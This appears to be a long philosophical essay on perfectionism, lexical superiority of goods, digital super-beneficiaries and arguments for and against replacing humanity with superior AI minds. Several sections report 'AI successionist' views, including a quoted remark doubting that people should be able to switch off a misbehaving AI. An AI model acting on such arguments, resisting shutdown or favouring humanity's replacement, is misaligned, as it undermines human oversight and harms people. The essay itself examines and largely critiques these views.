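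That conclusion depends on how the people behind the veil treat risk. Suppose greater minds copied themselves until they outnumbered us by 999 to 1, and a new principle would raise each of their lives from a score of 1,000 to 1,010 while reducing ours from 40 to 0. Someone who assumed she had an equal chance of being anyone, and who cared only about her average prospects, would accept it, because she would expect to gain 9.99 points and lose 0.04. Rawls does not allow this reasoning about basic liberties, because he thinks the parties cannot risk their freedom for the sake of a higher total. Our protection would therefore depend on this restriction, which many of his critics reject.

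Another difficulty comes from Rawls's account of when justice applies. He follows David Hume in assuming that people are similar enough in their physical and mental powers that no one can dominate the rest, and that they all gain by co-operating. Greater minds might be able to dominate us and might gain nothing from our help. If we dropped these assumptions because the veil of ignorance already hides who is strong, we would need another explanation of why beings that could do without us should accept terms that we could also accept. Scanlon's idea that institutions must be defensible to each person offers one, if the greater minds care about justifying themselves to us.

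Scanlon also describes a way Rawls's protection could fail even among minds that accept his principles. Rawls allows people to interfere with someone for her own good only if she evidently lacks reason or will, as infants do. Scanlon notes that this requires a standard of rationality, which Rawls takes from a normal adult in full possession of her faculties. In a society where most adults were greater minds, our best reasoning might look to them like a toddler's, and they might sincerely believe they ought to manage our lives.

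The remedy is to set the standard by what it takes to form and revise a plan of life, not by comparison with the ablest members of society. This fits Rawls's view that anyone with the minimum capacity has equal standing. His other conditions also help, since they require that the interference follow our own settled aims where these are known and that we be able to accept it as reasonable afterwards. A greater mind would then be allowed to stop a man from drinking poison he mistook for water, but not to make him study mathematics on the grounds that mathematicians have more excellent lives.

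None of this would stop people from choosing to serve greater minds. In Rowthorn's account, lesser talents support genius because doing so gives their lives significance, and some people might feel the same about a mind that could understand far more than any human. Rawls would let them form an association and give it their money and labour, but they could not vote to tax unwilling neighbours for the purpose or give up other people's liberties along with their own.

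## Goods that outrank any amount of lesser goods

If a perfectionist gives excellence only finite extra weight, enough poor lives can still outweigh excellent ones. To rule this out, the perfectionist has to claim that some goods outrank any amount of lesser goods. No amount of light music could then outweigh Mozart's, but a greater mind's works might also outrank everything human beings have ever made.

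Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, define two versions of the claim:

- **Strong superiority:** one A is better than any number of Bs.
- **Weak superiority:** some number of As is better than any number of Bs.

Philosophers often call strong superiority "lexical", by analogy with a dictionary, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first.

Most goods are not related in either way. A traveller may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but enough extra days in Copenhagen would change her mind. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this the Archimedean property of value. One good has this property relative to another if, for any amount of the second, some amount of the first is at least as good.

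### Mill, Ross and Newman

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of", he thought its quality matters so much that quantity hardly counts. Mill believed that people who know both kinds of pleasure do prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, and that few would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. If a fool or a pig disagrees, he wrote, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

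Mill limits his test to the quantity of a pleasure that our nature is capable of. A person can enjoy only so many dinners, so refusing to trade poetry for a lifetime of them does not show how poetry compares with a trillion lifetimes of them.

In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, Ross thought it likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work still placed virtue above pleasure, but treated pleasure as good in itself. Cardinal Newman made a similar claim about evils, that it would be less bad for all mankind to suffer extreme agony than for one person to commit one venial sin.

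These claims of strong superiority are very hard to believe. On Ross's view, a shopkeeper's honesty in returning one coin would be worth more than a lifetime of happiness for each of a billion people. Weak superiority is more plausible. The philosopher James Griffin suggested that fifty years with good relationships, some understanding, great beauty and a chance to accomplish something could outrank any number of years that were just worth living. He could still accept that a single hour of such a life would not outrank all those years.

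### Parfit and the best things in life

Derek Parfit used a claim of this kind to resist an argument about population. He compared ten billion people who all have excellent lives with a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Nothing bad happens to the people in the larger population, but their only good things are potatoes and muzak, the bland background music played in shops. If that population is large enough, it contains a greater total of whatever makes life worth living, just as a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each can hold more milk than a few full bottles. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) called the claim that such a population would be better the "Repugnant Conclusion".

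Parfit thought that the same problem arises within a single life. He imagined choosing between another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he called the Century of Ecstasy, and living for ever on muzak and potatoes, which he called the Drab Eternity. Each day of the Drab Eternity has some value, and its days never end. He still thought that the Century of Ecstasy would be better for him, and that no amount of the value in the Drab Eternity could match it.

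Parfit made a similar claim about populations by appealing to "the best things in life", meaning the best creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships, along with the other things that do most to make life worth living. On his version of perfectionism, a change that involves losing one of these things can be for the worse even if it greatly benefits the people it affects.

Parfit distinguished perfectionism from elitism, the view that the condition of the best-off people matters most. Suppose that people in one world often hear good music, while twice as many people in another hear even better music, but only a few times in their lives. Everyone in the larger world is worse off, but Parfit did not think it would be a worse world if all the best things there were better.

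The difference matters when the best-off people have to give something up. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, imagined a world in which a small group has a quality of life of 200, and a million times as many people have a quality of life of 1. If everyone moved to level 2, total well-being would nearly double and inequality would disappear. But people at level 2 have no art, science, deep love or other achievements, so Parfit thought the world would become worse. He allowed that we might still be obliged to bring about the more equal world.

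Derek Parfit had doubts about the perfectionist view that the best things in life outrank any amount of lesser goods. He thought it would be wrong to rank the prevention of great suffering below the best things in life. The view also seemed to him, "at times, crazy", because the best things are not sharply separate from the rest. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and by small steps we eventually reach muzak.

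### The chain from Mozart to muzak

In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz examined the idea that no series of small steps can cross a radical gap in value. They show that a chain like Parfit's must contain a break. In the following version, "a hundred Haydns" means a hundred works as good as Haydn's.

1. Suppose that some number of Mozarts, say forty, is better than any amount of muzak.
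2. Compare them with Haydn. If forty Mozarts are better than any number of Haydns, Mozart is weakly superior to Haydn, and the break comes there.
3. If not, some number of Haydns, say a hundred, is at least as good as forty Mozarts. A hundred Haydns must then be better than any amount of muzak, so Haydn is weakly superior to muzak, and the break comes there instead.
4. If we put more composers between Haydn and muzak, we can repeat the argument for each of them. That can move the break, but it cannot remove it.

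If enough Mozart outranks any amount of muzak, then somewhere in a gradual decline from Mozart to muzak, enough of one composer's music must outrank any amount of music by the next composer, who is only slightly worse.

Even if a single Mozart is better than any amount of muzak, we need a further principle, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Independence, to conclude that the break is a strong one. It says that A is at least as good as B if and only if replacing B with A in any larger collection gives a collection that is at least as good. Suppose there are ten steps from Mozart down to muzak, and at each step three of the lesser works are at least as good as one of the better works. By Independence, we can replace one Mozart with three Haydns, each Haydn with three works by the next composer, and so on. After ten steps we have 59,049 pieces of muzak that are together at least as good as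 one Mozart, which contradicts the assumption that one Mozart is better than any amount of muzak.

Without Independence, the break can be much less sharp. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example in which three objects, which we can call Mozart, Haydn and light music, have values of 5, 3 and 2, and each further object of the same kind adds half as much as the one before.

| | One work | Two works | Three works | Any number |
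|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | less than 10 |
| Haydn | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | less than 6 |
| Light music | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | less than 4 |

One Mozart is better than any amount of light music, but three Haydns are better than one Mozart, and three pieces of light music are better than one Haydn. Mozart is therefore strongly superior to light music, but only weakly superior to Haydn, and Haydn is only weakly superior to light music. The weak superiority holds because two Mozarts are better than any number of Haydns, and two Haydns are better than any amount of light music.

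### Which premise to give up

We can avoid the break by denying that any amount of Mozart outranks every amount of muzak. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this denial is more attractive for some goods than for others. It is hard to believe that enough pleasure of one intensity could outrank any amount of slightly less intense pleasure. If there is a smooth range of pleasures between the most and least intense, perhaps no amount of one pleasure outranks every amount of another.

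We could instead accept the break and deny that it is as radical as it sounds. One thing can be weakly superior to another even if it is only slightly better, or not better at all. Suppose each work of one kind adds 3 units of value, while the first work of a second kind adds 4 and each further one adds half as much as the last. A single work of the second kind is then better than a single work of the first, but three works of the first kind are worth 9, which is more than any number of the second, since their total never reaches 8. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this response less troubling for theories that list several objective goods, including perfectionist ones.

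Denying Independence lets us avoid strong breaks, but it also means that replacing part of a collection with something better can make the collection worse. In the table, three Haydns are better than one Mozart. But two Mozarts are worth 7.5, and if we swap each of them for three Haydns, we end up with six Haydns worth about 5.9, so at least one of the swaps made things worse. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* shows that even a weaker principle, that replacing part of a collection with something at least as good never makes the collection worse, removes the difference between weak and strong superiority. Anyone who accepts only weak superiority must therefore reject this weaker principle too.

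In 2016 Parfit denied completeness, the assumption that for any two things, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Being a doctor, for example, might be neither better nor worse than either being a fairly successful writer or being a slightly more successful one, even though the second writing career is better than the first. Parfit called the doctor's career and either writer's career "imprecisely equally good". Because this relation isn't transitive, many small steps that each make things neither better nor worse can add up to a change for the worse. Parfit could then say that a larger population with slightly worse lives is not better than a smaller one, though it need not be worse, and that a vast population with lives barely worth living is much worse.

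This makes the break easier to accept without removing it altogether. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, even without completeness, the chain must contain two neighbours where no amount of one is better than some amount of the other, higher good. Parfit could agree, because he thought this was true of many neighbours. He admitted that in some cases it was implausible that a much larger gain for other people could fail to make the world better because of a small loss of quality, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible.

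Others think this solution fails or is unnecessary. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that it has objectionable implications of its own. Broome says the argument Parfit was trying to answer commits the "continuum fallacy".

### Above Mozart

Parfit extended his chain downwards, from human beings through our evolutionary ancestors to the earliest animals that could feel anything. He found it repugnant to think that the existence of enough animals with slight pleasures, like those of a lizard in the sun, could be better than that of many people living the best human lives. But his argument doesn't require the chain to stop with us, and our lives might compare to those of a much greater mind as animals' lives compare to ours.

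In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagined what life might be like with vastly better capacities. On your 170th birthday you are healthy and happy, you have invented new art forms, and you listen to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". A perfectionist who accepts this comparison and thinks that Mozart outranks any amount of muzak seems committed to thinking that the new music would outrank any amount of Mozart, though Bostrom did not claim this himself.

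Mill's test gives a similar result. Only beings with the greater capacities could compare both kinds of music. If they wouldn't give up their own music for any amount of Mozart, our disagreement would count for no more than the pig's.

In Hauskeller and Scarry's *Beauty* (2023), Michael Hauskeller is put off by the prospect that Mozart could sound like bad muzak to greater listeners. His reaction may only reflect attachment to what we already enjoy, but it also raises a difficulty for Mill's test, which requires judges who are equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. If the greater listeners could no longer enjoy Mozart, they would not be qualified to judge. Mill noticed that people can lose their capacity for higher pleasures, and greater minds might lose the capacity for ours.

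There is also a principled reason why the break might come below us and not above us. Griffin's fifty good years contain relationships, understanding and accomplishment, which the drab life lacks entirely. If goods outrank others because they introduce something that was missing, a mind with more understanding than ours would not outrank us in this way, since we already have some. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a "lexical-threshold view" to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while still ranking populations by total well-being. A perfectionist could similarly propose a single threshold that good human lives already exceed.

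This reply is reasonable if greater minds would only have more of the goods we already have. But Bostrom's imagined person enjoys thoughts and feelings that ordinary humans could never have. If those include a new kind of good, our lives lack it as completely as the drab lives lack love and art, and the argument for a break applies again. We also have an interest in believing that no such goods exist.

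### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more happiness from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If we ought to maximise total happiness, we ought to give it everything. Nozick took this to be an objection to utilitarianism.

Parfit did not think the utility monster was a good objection. To gain so much from all of humanity's resources, the monster would need a life millions of times as much worth living as ours, and we cannot imagine such a life even dimly. He considered the vast population with muzak and potatoes to be another utility monster, one we can imagine because its enormous total comes from the number of people rather than the quality of anyone's life.

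A perfectionist monster would be a mind whose works outranked any amount of ours. It would be as hard to imagine as Nozick's monster, but more dangerous in one respect. A utilitarian would give Nozick's monster a loaf of bread only if it gained more from the loaf than a hungry person would, so if its life improved by 40 units and hers by 50, she would get the loaf. But if the perfectionist monster's works were strongly superior to all human goods, and Independence held, then using the loaf to let it complete one more work, however slight, would be better than anything human beings could do with the loaf.

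Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that something like Nozick's utility monster may become possible. They call it a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", a being whose moral status is higher than ours, since a being could be either one without being the other.

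Their argument does not depend on ecstatic experiences. Software is easy to copy, so the number of digital minds could grow very quickly. They might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. They might also use little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

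Digital minds could also have more of the goods on perfectionist lists. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that they could develop intellectual virtues beyond the human range, begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation, and pursue increasingly elaborate projects without getting tired or distracted. These "super-achievers" would do very well on Hurka's account of achievement, on which complex plans are valuable. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure what superhuman flourishing would mean if flourishing consists in realising one's own nature.

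Someone who rejects utilitarianism still has to consider these minds, because they might have strong claims to public money or natural resources. If a government paid every citizen a basic income, for example, rapidly copied minds could exhaust its budget.

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom estimate it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could produce enormous wealth. They therefore think that people who disagree about the first two policies, or are unsure which is right, should want the compromise.

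A perfectionist who accepts Independence and thinks the greater minds' works are strongly superior cannot make the same argument. Giving us 0.01% loses some of the higher good, and no benefit to human beings makes up for that loss, however small it is. She might still support the compromise because she is not certain her theory is true, or because she thinks, as Parfit allowed, that we sometimes ought to choose the worse outcome.

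### Ways to avoid the perfectionist monster

**A ceiling on value.** If each further work of a given kind adds half as much value as the last, as in the table, the total value of Mozart's works can never reach 10. A single piece worth 11 by a greater mind would then outrank any number of works by Mozart, so a ceiling on the value of human works helps to create the monster.

But the value of the greater mind's works may also have a ceiling. If each new piece adds half as much value as the last, the eleventh adds only about 0.01, while a first Mozart piece adds 5. If we can add the values of different kinds of music, we would do better to keep some resources for Mozart after the greater mind's first few pieces, even though its music is still strongly superior to his. So strong superiority does not by itself imply that the greater mind should get all the resources.

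This escape depends on treating all the greater mind's works as one kind. If the mind kept inventing new art forms, as Bostrom imagines, each would start at full value. Parfit had another objection to ceilings. Each person's suffering is just as bad however many others suffer, and he thought it implausible to cap the value of good lives but not the badness of bad ones.

The works of a greater mind could outrank Mozart's only if the two could be compared. Parfit argued that even very different things can be compared when the gap between them is large enough. Einstein and Bach may be only imprecisely equal, but Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. Imprecision would keep the works of somewhat greater minds from outranking ours, but it would do less to prevent this the further those minds surpassed us.

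The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports finite weights on the grounds that seeing a Picasso may be a finer experience than seeing a Braque, but hardly an infinitely finer one. If one piece by a greater mind were worth a thousand Mozarts, then 1,001 Mozarts would be worth more, so the perfectionist monster would be only an unusually productive super-beneficiary. Giving human beings 0.01% of resources would then sacrifice relatively little value, and a second value, such as fairness, could justify it.

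By the same reasoning, enough muzak would be worth more than all of Mozart. Parfit could not accept that, and many people who care about excellence will not either. Still, finite weights are the simplest way to avoid the monster, because they require neither a ceiling nor a threshold that happens to lie just below us.

Even if the compromise is justified, Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making it last once digital minds vastly outnumber us. One of their suggestions is to design a large majority of digital minds to want to uphold it. They ask whether it would be wrong to shape a mind's preferences so that it consents, since many people would object to genetically engineering human children in the same way.

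## Replacing humanity with greater minds, and the case for keeping what exists

Shulman and Bostrom would leave humans 0.01% of all resources and give digital minds the rest. A perfectionist who wants as much excellence as possible may ask why humans should keep even that much.

1. Rational excellence, such as knowledge and achievement, is good in itself.
2. Its value does not depend on what kind of being has it.
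3. Artificial minds could have far more of it than human beings.
4. Everyone should promote what is good impartially.
5. Keeping humanity would leave the world with less rational excellence than replacing it.
6. Therefore, once we can replace humanity with such minds, we should.

Hedonists deny that excellence is good in itself, human-nature perfectionists tie its value to being human, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can know or achieve anything. Someone who accepts the argument on all these points can still reject its conclusion, because she may think that promoting value is not the only proper response to it, or that humanity could continue without much loss of excellence in the world.

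### The people who want successors

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel warns that "AI successionists" may win unless we create a new humanism. By her definition, which Torres quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), successionists think AI is "our rightful heir" and "the next step in cosmic evolution". They also think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values.

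People who welcome humanity's replacement by AI disagree about what would make artificial minds superior. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, comes closest to the perfectionist argument. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that the light of humanity, which he describes as our understanding, our intelligence and perhaps our consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". The writer David A. Price later interviewed him for an essay about people Price called "cheerful apocalyptics", described in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaved. He added that he doesn't think "there's anything sacred about human DNA".

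Dan Faggella, who runs the firm Emerj AI Research, hopes for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that we would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity. It must have consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, roughly the power to keep developing itself and creating new kinds of value. In a conversation with Robert Wright for NonZero Newsletter (2026), he discussed whether it matters that AI is sentient and which kinds of succession we should avoid. The British cosmologist Martin Rees appeared on Faggella's podcast, and The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* is headlined "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees thinks humanity is a stepping stone from Darwinian life to a new kind of intelligence.

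Faggella's condition would rule out the brilliant mind that feels nothing. Sutton's remark leaves unclear whether he would too, because he mentions understanding and consciousness together, and a mind might have one without the other. The appeal to evolution does not further support either of them since, as Nietzsche recognised, a kind of being can displace its rivals without being higher.

Few people who build AI seem to hold the full view. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a small group has "successionist-lite" opinions: they are indifferent to a future run by AIs or would even prefer one. Some people who want AIs in charge do not want them to replace us. Forethought, for example, has published an argument for handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions, on the grounds that they are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at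 deciding. A perfectionist could accept that argument and still want human life to continue.

Torres objects that the label "AI successionism" makes the idea of replacing our species seem less common than it is. Many influential people in Silicon Valley reject successionism because they want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with enhanced bodies or minds copied into computers. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that we can survive superhuman AI only by merging with machines. Torres distinguishes the "replacement view" that posthumans should take our place from the "coexistence view" that they should live beside us, and thinks that coexistence would soon lead to replacement.

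The distinction between transformed humans and separately created machines also matters for the argument. If people gradually became greater minds, the world might gain excellence without losing humanity. Torres calls all these positions "pro-extinctionism", though some people who hold them hope that nobody will have to die out.

### Shiller's defence of replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for replacement on the basis of welfare rather than excellence. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out human vices such as cruelty.

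Shiller starts from a judgement most people share, that it would be wrong to do great harm to the climate for a modest profit, even if the people who suffered would never have been born had we chosen otherwise. We evidently have reasons to avoid making the future worse that do not depend on harming any particular person. Shiller sees no good way to accept these reasons while denying that we have similar reasons to make the future better. He therefore proposes that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who they are.

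Shiller concludes that if artificial beings could have much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. Humanity could peter out as each generation had fewer children than the last, and the last humans would have artificial descendants for company. He does not propose to kill anyone or to override the wishes of people alive now. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but not that refusing would be wrong.

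Gwen Bradford's work on achievement suggests an objection, since people with no limitations would have nothing difficult to overcome. Shiller has a good reply, which is that we could give artificial beings whatever limitations made their lives best, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those were ours. Another objection is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than we do, and that we could keep "a token number" of human beings in small communities if diversity required it.

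Human-like lives that continue after our deaths may also give meaning to our projects, because few people would work on a cure or a cathedral if the world were about to end. But Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that artificial descendants could provide such lives, and even make our own more meaningful. So the importance of having successors does not show that they must be human.

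Shiller's calculation is more doubtful in how it counts the harms of replacement. It includes any discomfort living people would feel, but gives no weight to the disappearance of humanity in itself once artificial beings with better lives have taken our place. He accepts that a critic might say something valuable about us is irreplaceable, but he thinks the obvious candidate is our naturalness, and that treating it as a chief virtue would be ad hoc. G. A. Cohen's explanation of why a valuable thing may be irreplaceable does not appeal to naturalness.

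### Valuing a statue and valuing its beauty

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with an imaginary case. Michelangelo has carved his *David* from a unique piece of stone, and later realises that he could have used it to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. He can still do so, but only by destroying *David*. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better and that he would succeed in carving it.

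If beauty is all that matters, he should do it, but Cohen thinks he should not. Someone who would gladly trade *David* for any slightly more beautiful statue treats it as a container for beauty, as a banknote is a container for purchasing power. Nobody has reason to regret losing a ten-dollar note on receiving another. But if *David* is valuable for its own sake, we should care about *David* itself, and gaining *Eve* does not make up for its loss, even though the world has more beauty than before.

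Cohen distinguishes two kinds of value that a substitute may lack. A thing has particular value when it deserves to be valued as the very thing it is, as *David* does. It has personal value when someone has a special relation to it. A bride may keep her wedding dress because of her history with it, even if anyone else would prefer a better dress. Cohen adds that we should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

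Cohen does not think the bias is absolute, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which the essay later appeared. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu explain that a large enough gain can justify replacing a valuable thing, and that Cohen thinks justice always overrides the bias. Even then, we should lament what we have lost.

Cohen's view conflicts with the premise that everyone should impartially promote what is good, but only with the part about promoting. A visitor from Peru has as much reason to preserve *David* as a Florentine does, because particular value does not depend on anyone's point of view. So a person can be impartial and still refuse to replace a valuable thing with a better one. Personal value is different, because a bride's reason to keep her wedding dress is hers alone.

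A consequentialist, who thinks we should always bring about the best outcome, can try to account for these examples. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value, which would make *David* better than *Eve*. A variation on the statue case supports this. Suppose Michelangelo made *Eve* without harming *David*, and a minute later thought of something better to carve from *Eve*. Destroying *Eve* then seems much less bad, probably because nobody has admired it yet and it has almost no history. Humanity has a great deal of history, so this explanation also gives some reason to keep us. It would weaken the case for replacement without changing its form, since enough excellence could still outweigh the history.

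### Whether this is only a bias

People often prefer things as they are for no good reason. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests, and customers objected so strongly that the company brought the old one back. In psychology experiments, more people choose an option when told it is the existing arrangement than when they see the same choices presented neutrally.

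Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, discusses Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's test for irrational preferences for the status quo. Suppose someone opposes raising human intelligence but would not want to lower it either. She seems to think that its present level is the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless she can explain why that level is best, we should suspect that she prefers it only because it is the present one. People who oppose replacing humanity face a similar challenge, since few of them would want to replace us with less excellent beings.

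Nebel thinks Cohen's principle gives such people a partial defence. A change in either direction might destroy an existing thing of value, such as our present way of life, and they can object to both changes on that ground without believing that our way of life is the best possible. The defence is only partial because a sufficiently good change may still be worth making.

Cohen's principle also does not justify every preference for the status quo. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with new signs and new memories for every driver, at no cost. Driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake, so the principle gives Parliament no reason to refuse. The Book of Job is a better analogy for replacing humanity. After Satan kills Job's children, God gives him ten more, but we still think Job has something to regret.

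A sceptic can say that the principle merely restates the bias in respectable terms, and Nebel does not offer a new argument for the principle in that paper. One way to test it is to reverse the positions. If artificial minds had populated the Earth for thousands of years, and somebody proposed to phase them out in favour of slightly more excellent human beings, someone who follows Cohen should oppose that as well. If she does, her objection to our replacement is not simply favouritism towards her own kind.

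Nebel's later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), raises more serious doubts about Cohen's principle. Nebel points out that we do not want to preserve everything that is valuable for its own sake. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but we would happily exchange it for a more pleasant one. Sandcastles and pavement drawings can be beautiful, but we have no reason to make them last for ever. If All Souls College in Oxford became a Christian rock label and we could reverse the change the next day, Cohen's principle would give us a reason to preserve the label but none to restore the college.

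Samuel Scheffler's alternative is that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value, because valuing something involves being attached to it. Quigley (2024) develops a similar view in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, partly on the ground that severing attachments is painful. Attachment-based views explain why we don't cling to sensations. But Nebel objects that we also have reason to protect things nobody is attached to, such as a beautiful planet nobody has seen. These views would also give humanity little protection if people lost interest in its future, as Shiller's last generations might.

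Nebel proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we should preserve them when and because it is good for them to continue. On this view, we regret a death because the person has lost something, and creating another happy person does not restore it to her. Pleasures do not matter for their own sakes, because we care about them for the sake of the people who feel them. Nebel thinks the same reasoning may apply to friendships, works of art and ecosystems.

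### Whether humanity is a thing worth keeping

If only individual people are worth preserving in Nebel's sense, his view implies that killing them is wrong but gives no reason to reject Shiller's proposal. In a gradual replacement, everyone alive now could live a full life, and the human children who would otherwise have been born would lose nothing, because they would never exist. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu notice a similar gap in Cohen's argument. The humans who actually exist are particular individuals, and it is unclear how a reason to preserve them could extend to people who do not exist yet.

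To resist gradual replacement, a conservative has to say that humanity is itself a thing that exists now and could continue, which is reasonable. All Souls College has outlived every fellow it elected before the last century, and it is more than its current members. Humanity also persists while its members change. Parents raise their children in languages they learned from their parents, and people finish what others began, as when mathematicians answer each other's questions centuries later. If everyone died childless at a great age, nobody's life would be cut short, but these languages and projects would end.

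In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has value for its own sake because of capacities such as language, rational thought, moral understanding, art and science, and that valuing it in this way involves wanting it to survive. This reason for wanting humanity to survive does not come from the happiness of future people, so it does not imply that we should have as many children as we can. Similarly, people can care about the survival of tigers without wanting as many tigers as possible.

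The capacities that Frick mentions are mostly the ones perfectionists admire, and artificial minds might have all of them to a higher degree. If these capacities were what we should preserve, replacing humanity with such minds would preserve them. Frick's conclusion therefore needs Cohen's distinction between a valuable thing and the features that make it valuable. Beauty is the reason to care about *David*, but the thing to care about is the statue itself. In the same way, reason and art may explain why humanity is worth keeping, but they would not make humanity interchangeable with anything else that had them. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça 2024) combines the two ideas. It argues that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction, but that if a severe threat made extinction likely, it might be useful to create a successor to pass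 that value on to. This would be closer to saving part of what is valuable about humanity from a disaster than to replacing humanity with something better.

Anyone who values humanity as a particular thing also has to say what would count as its end. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its character without staying exactly the same. The college has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still the same institution, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would be an intrusion. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu make the same point about people. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily over several generations, and nobody thinks that humanity ended as a result.

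Cohen was wary of enhancement. He imagined a man who replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and found the scene ghastly. He would not have wanted genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, partly because those traits help make us the particular creatures we cherish. One of his examples is envy, though it is hard to see why envy is worth keeping. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu describe a husband who takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is destroying his marriage. He too is conserving something, since the drug helps him keep his marriage, which is more valuable than his envy.

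Many enhancements also conserve things we would otherwise lose. A drug that prevented old people's memories from fading would preserve what they already had. Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, arguing that we may need enhancement to preserve our present values. As machines become more capable, people who stayed as they are might lose the place in the world that gives those values their point.

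On this view, the transformed humans whom Torres describes might continue humanity if the change were gradual and they kept enough of its history and relationships. Sutton's comparison of AIs to children would extend this reasoning to machines. The comparison is stronger than it looks, since AI systems learn from human writing and children need not resemble their parents in every way. But children join a family and a society that continue around them, whereas machines that replaced humanity would inherit its writing after the people were gone.

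### The human prejudice

Bernard Williams gave a different reason to side with humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He thought there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings are either important or unimportant. We are important to ourselves, and we can care about one another without being important from any such point of view.

Critics often compare this attitude to racism, and Shiller also groups attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own race or sex. Williams thought the comparison was superficial. A racist who is asked why skin colour should matter usually offers a further, false claim, such as that members of the other race are less intelligent. By contrast, "she is a human being" seems to make sense as a reason by itself.

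Williams also imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who came to Earth and decided, after careful study, that this part of the universe would be better without us. If some humans found their reasoning persuasive and wanted to help, he thought we could properly ask them which side they were on. Someone could oppose the aliens without finding a mistake in their judgment about value, and there might not be one.

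Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) develop a similar idea in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. Just as people may give special weight to their own projects and families, perhaps we may be partial to human nature because it is ours, even if it has no special value in itself. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* argues that Cohen's conservatism is not enough to revive the usual objections to enhancement, and that reasonable partiality has to supplement it.

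This kind of reason is an objection to the word "impartially" in the argument for replacement. Parents do not have to give up their child so that strangers can raise a cleverer one, and a perfectionist can accept this while thinking that the cleverer child would have a more excellent life. But partiality has limits. A father may save his own daughter before a stranger, but he may not take a stranger's kidney to improve her health. If artificial minds had moral status, preferring humanity might permit us not to create more of them, but not to mistreat the ones we had already made.

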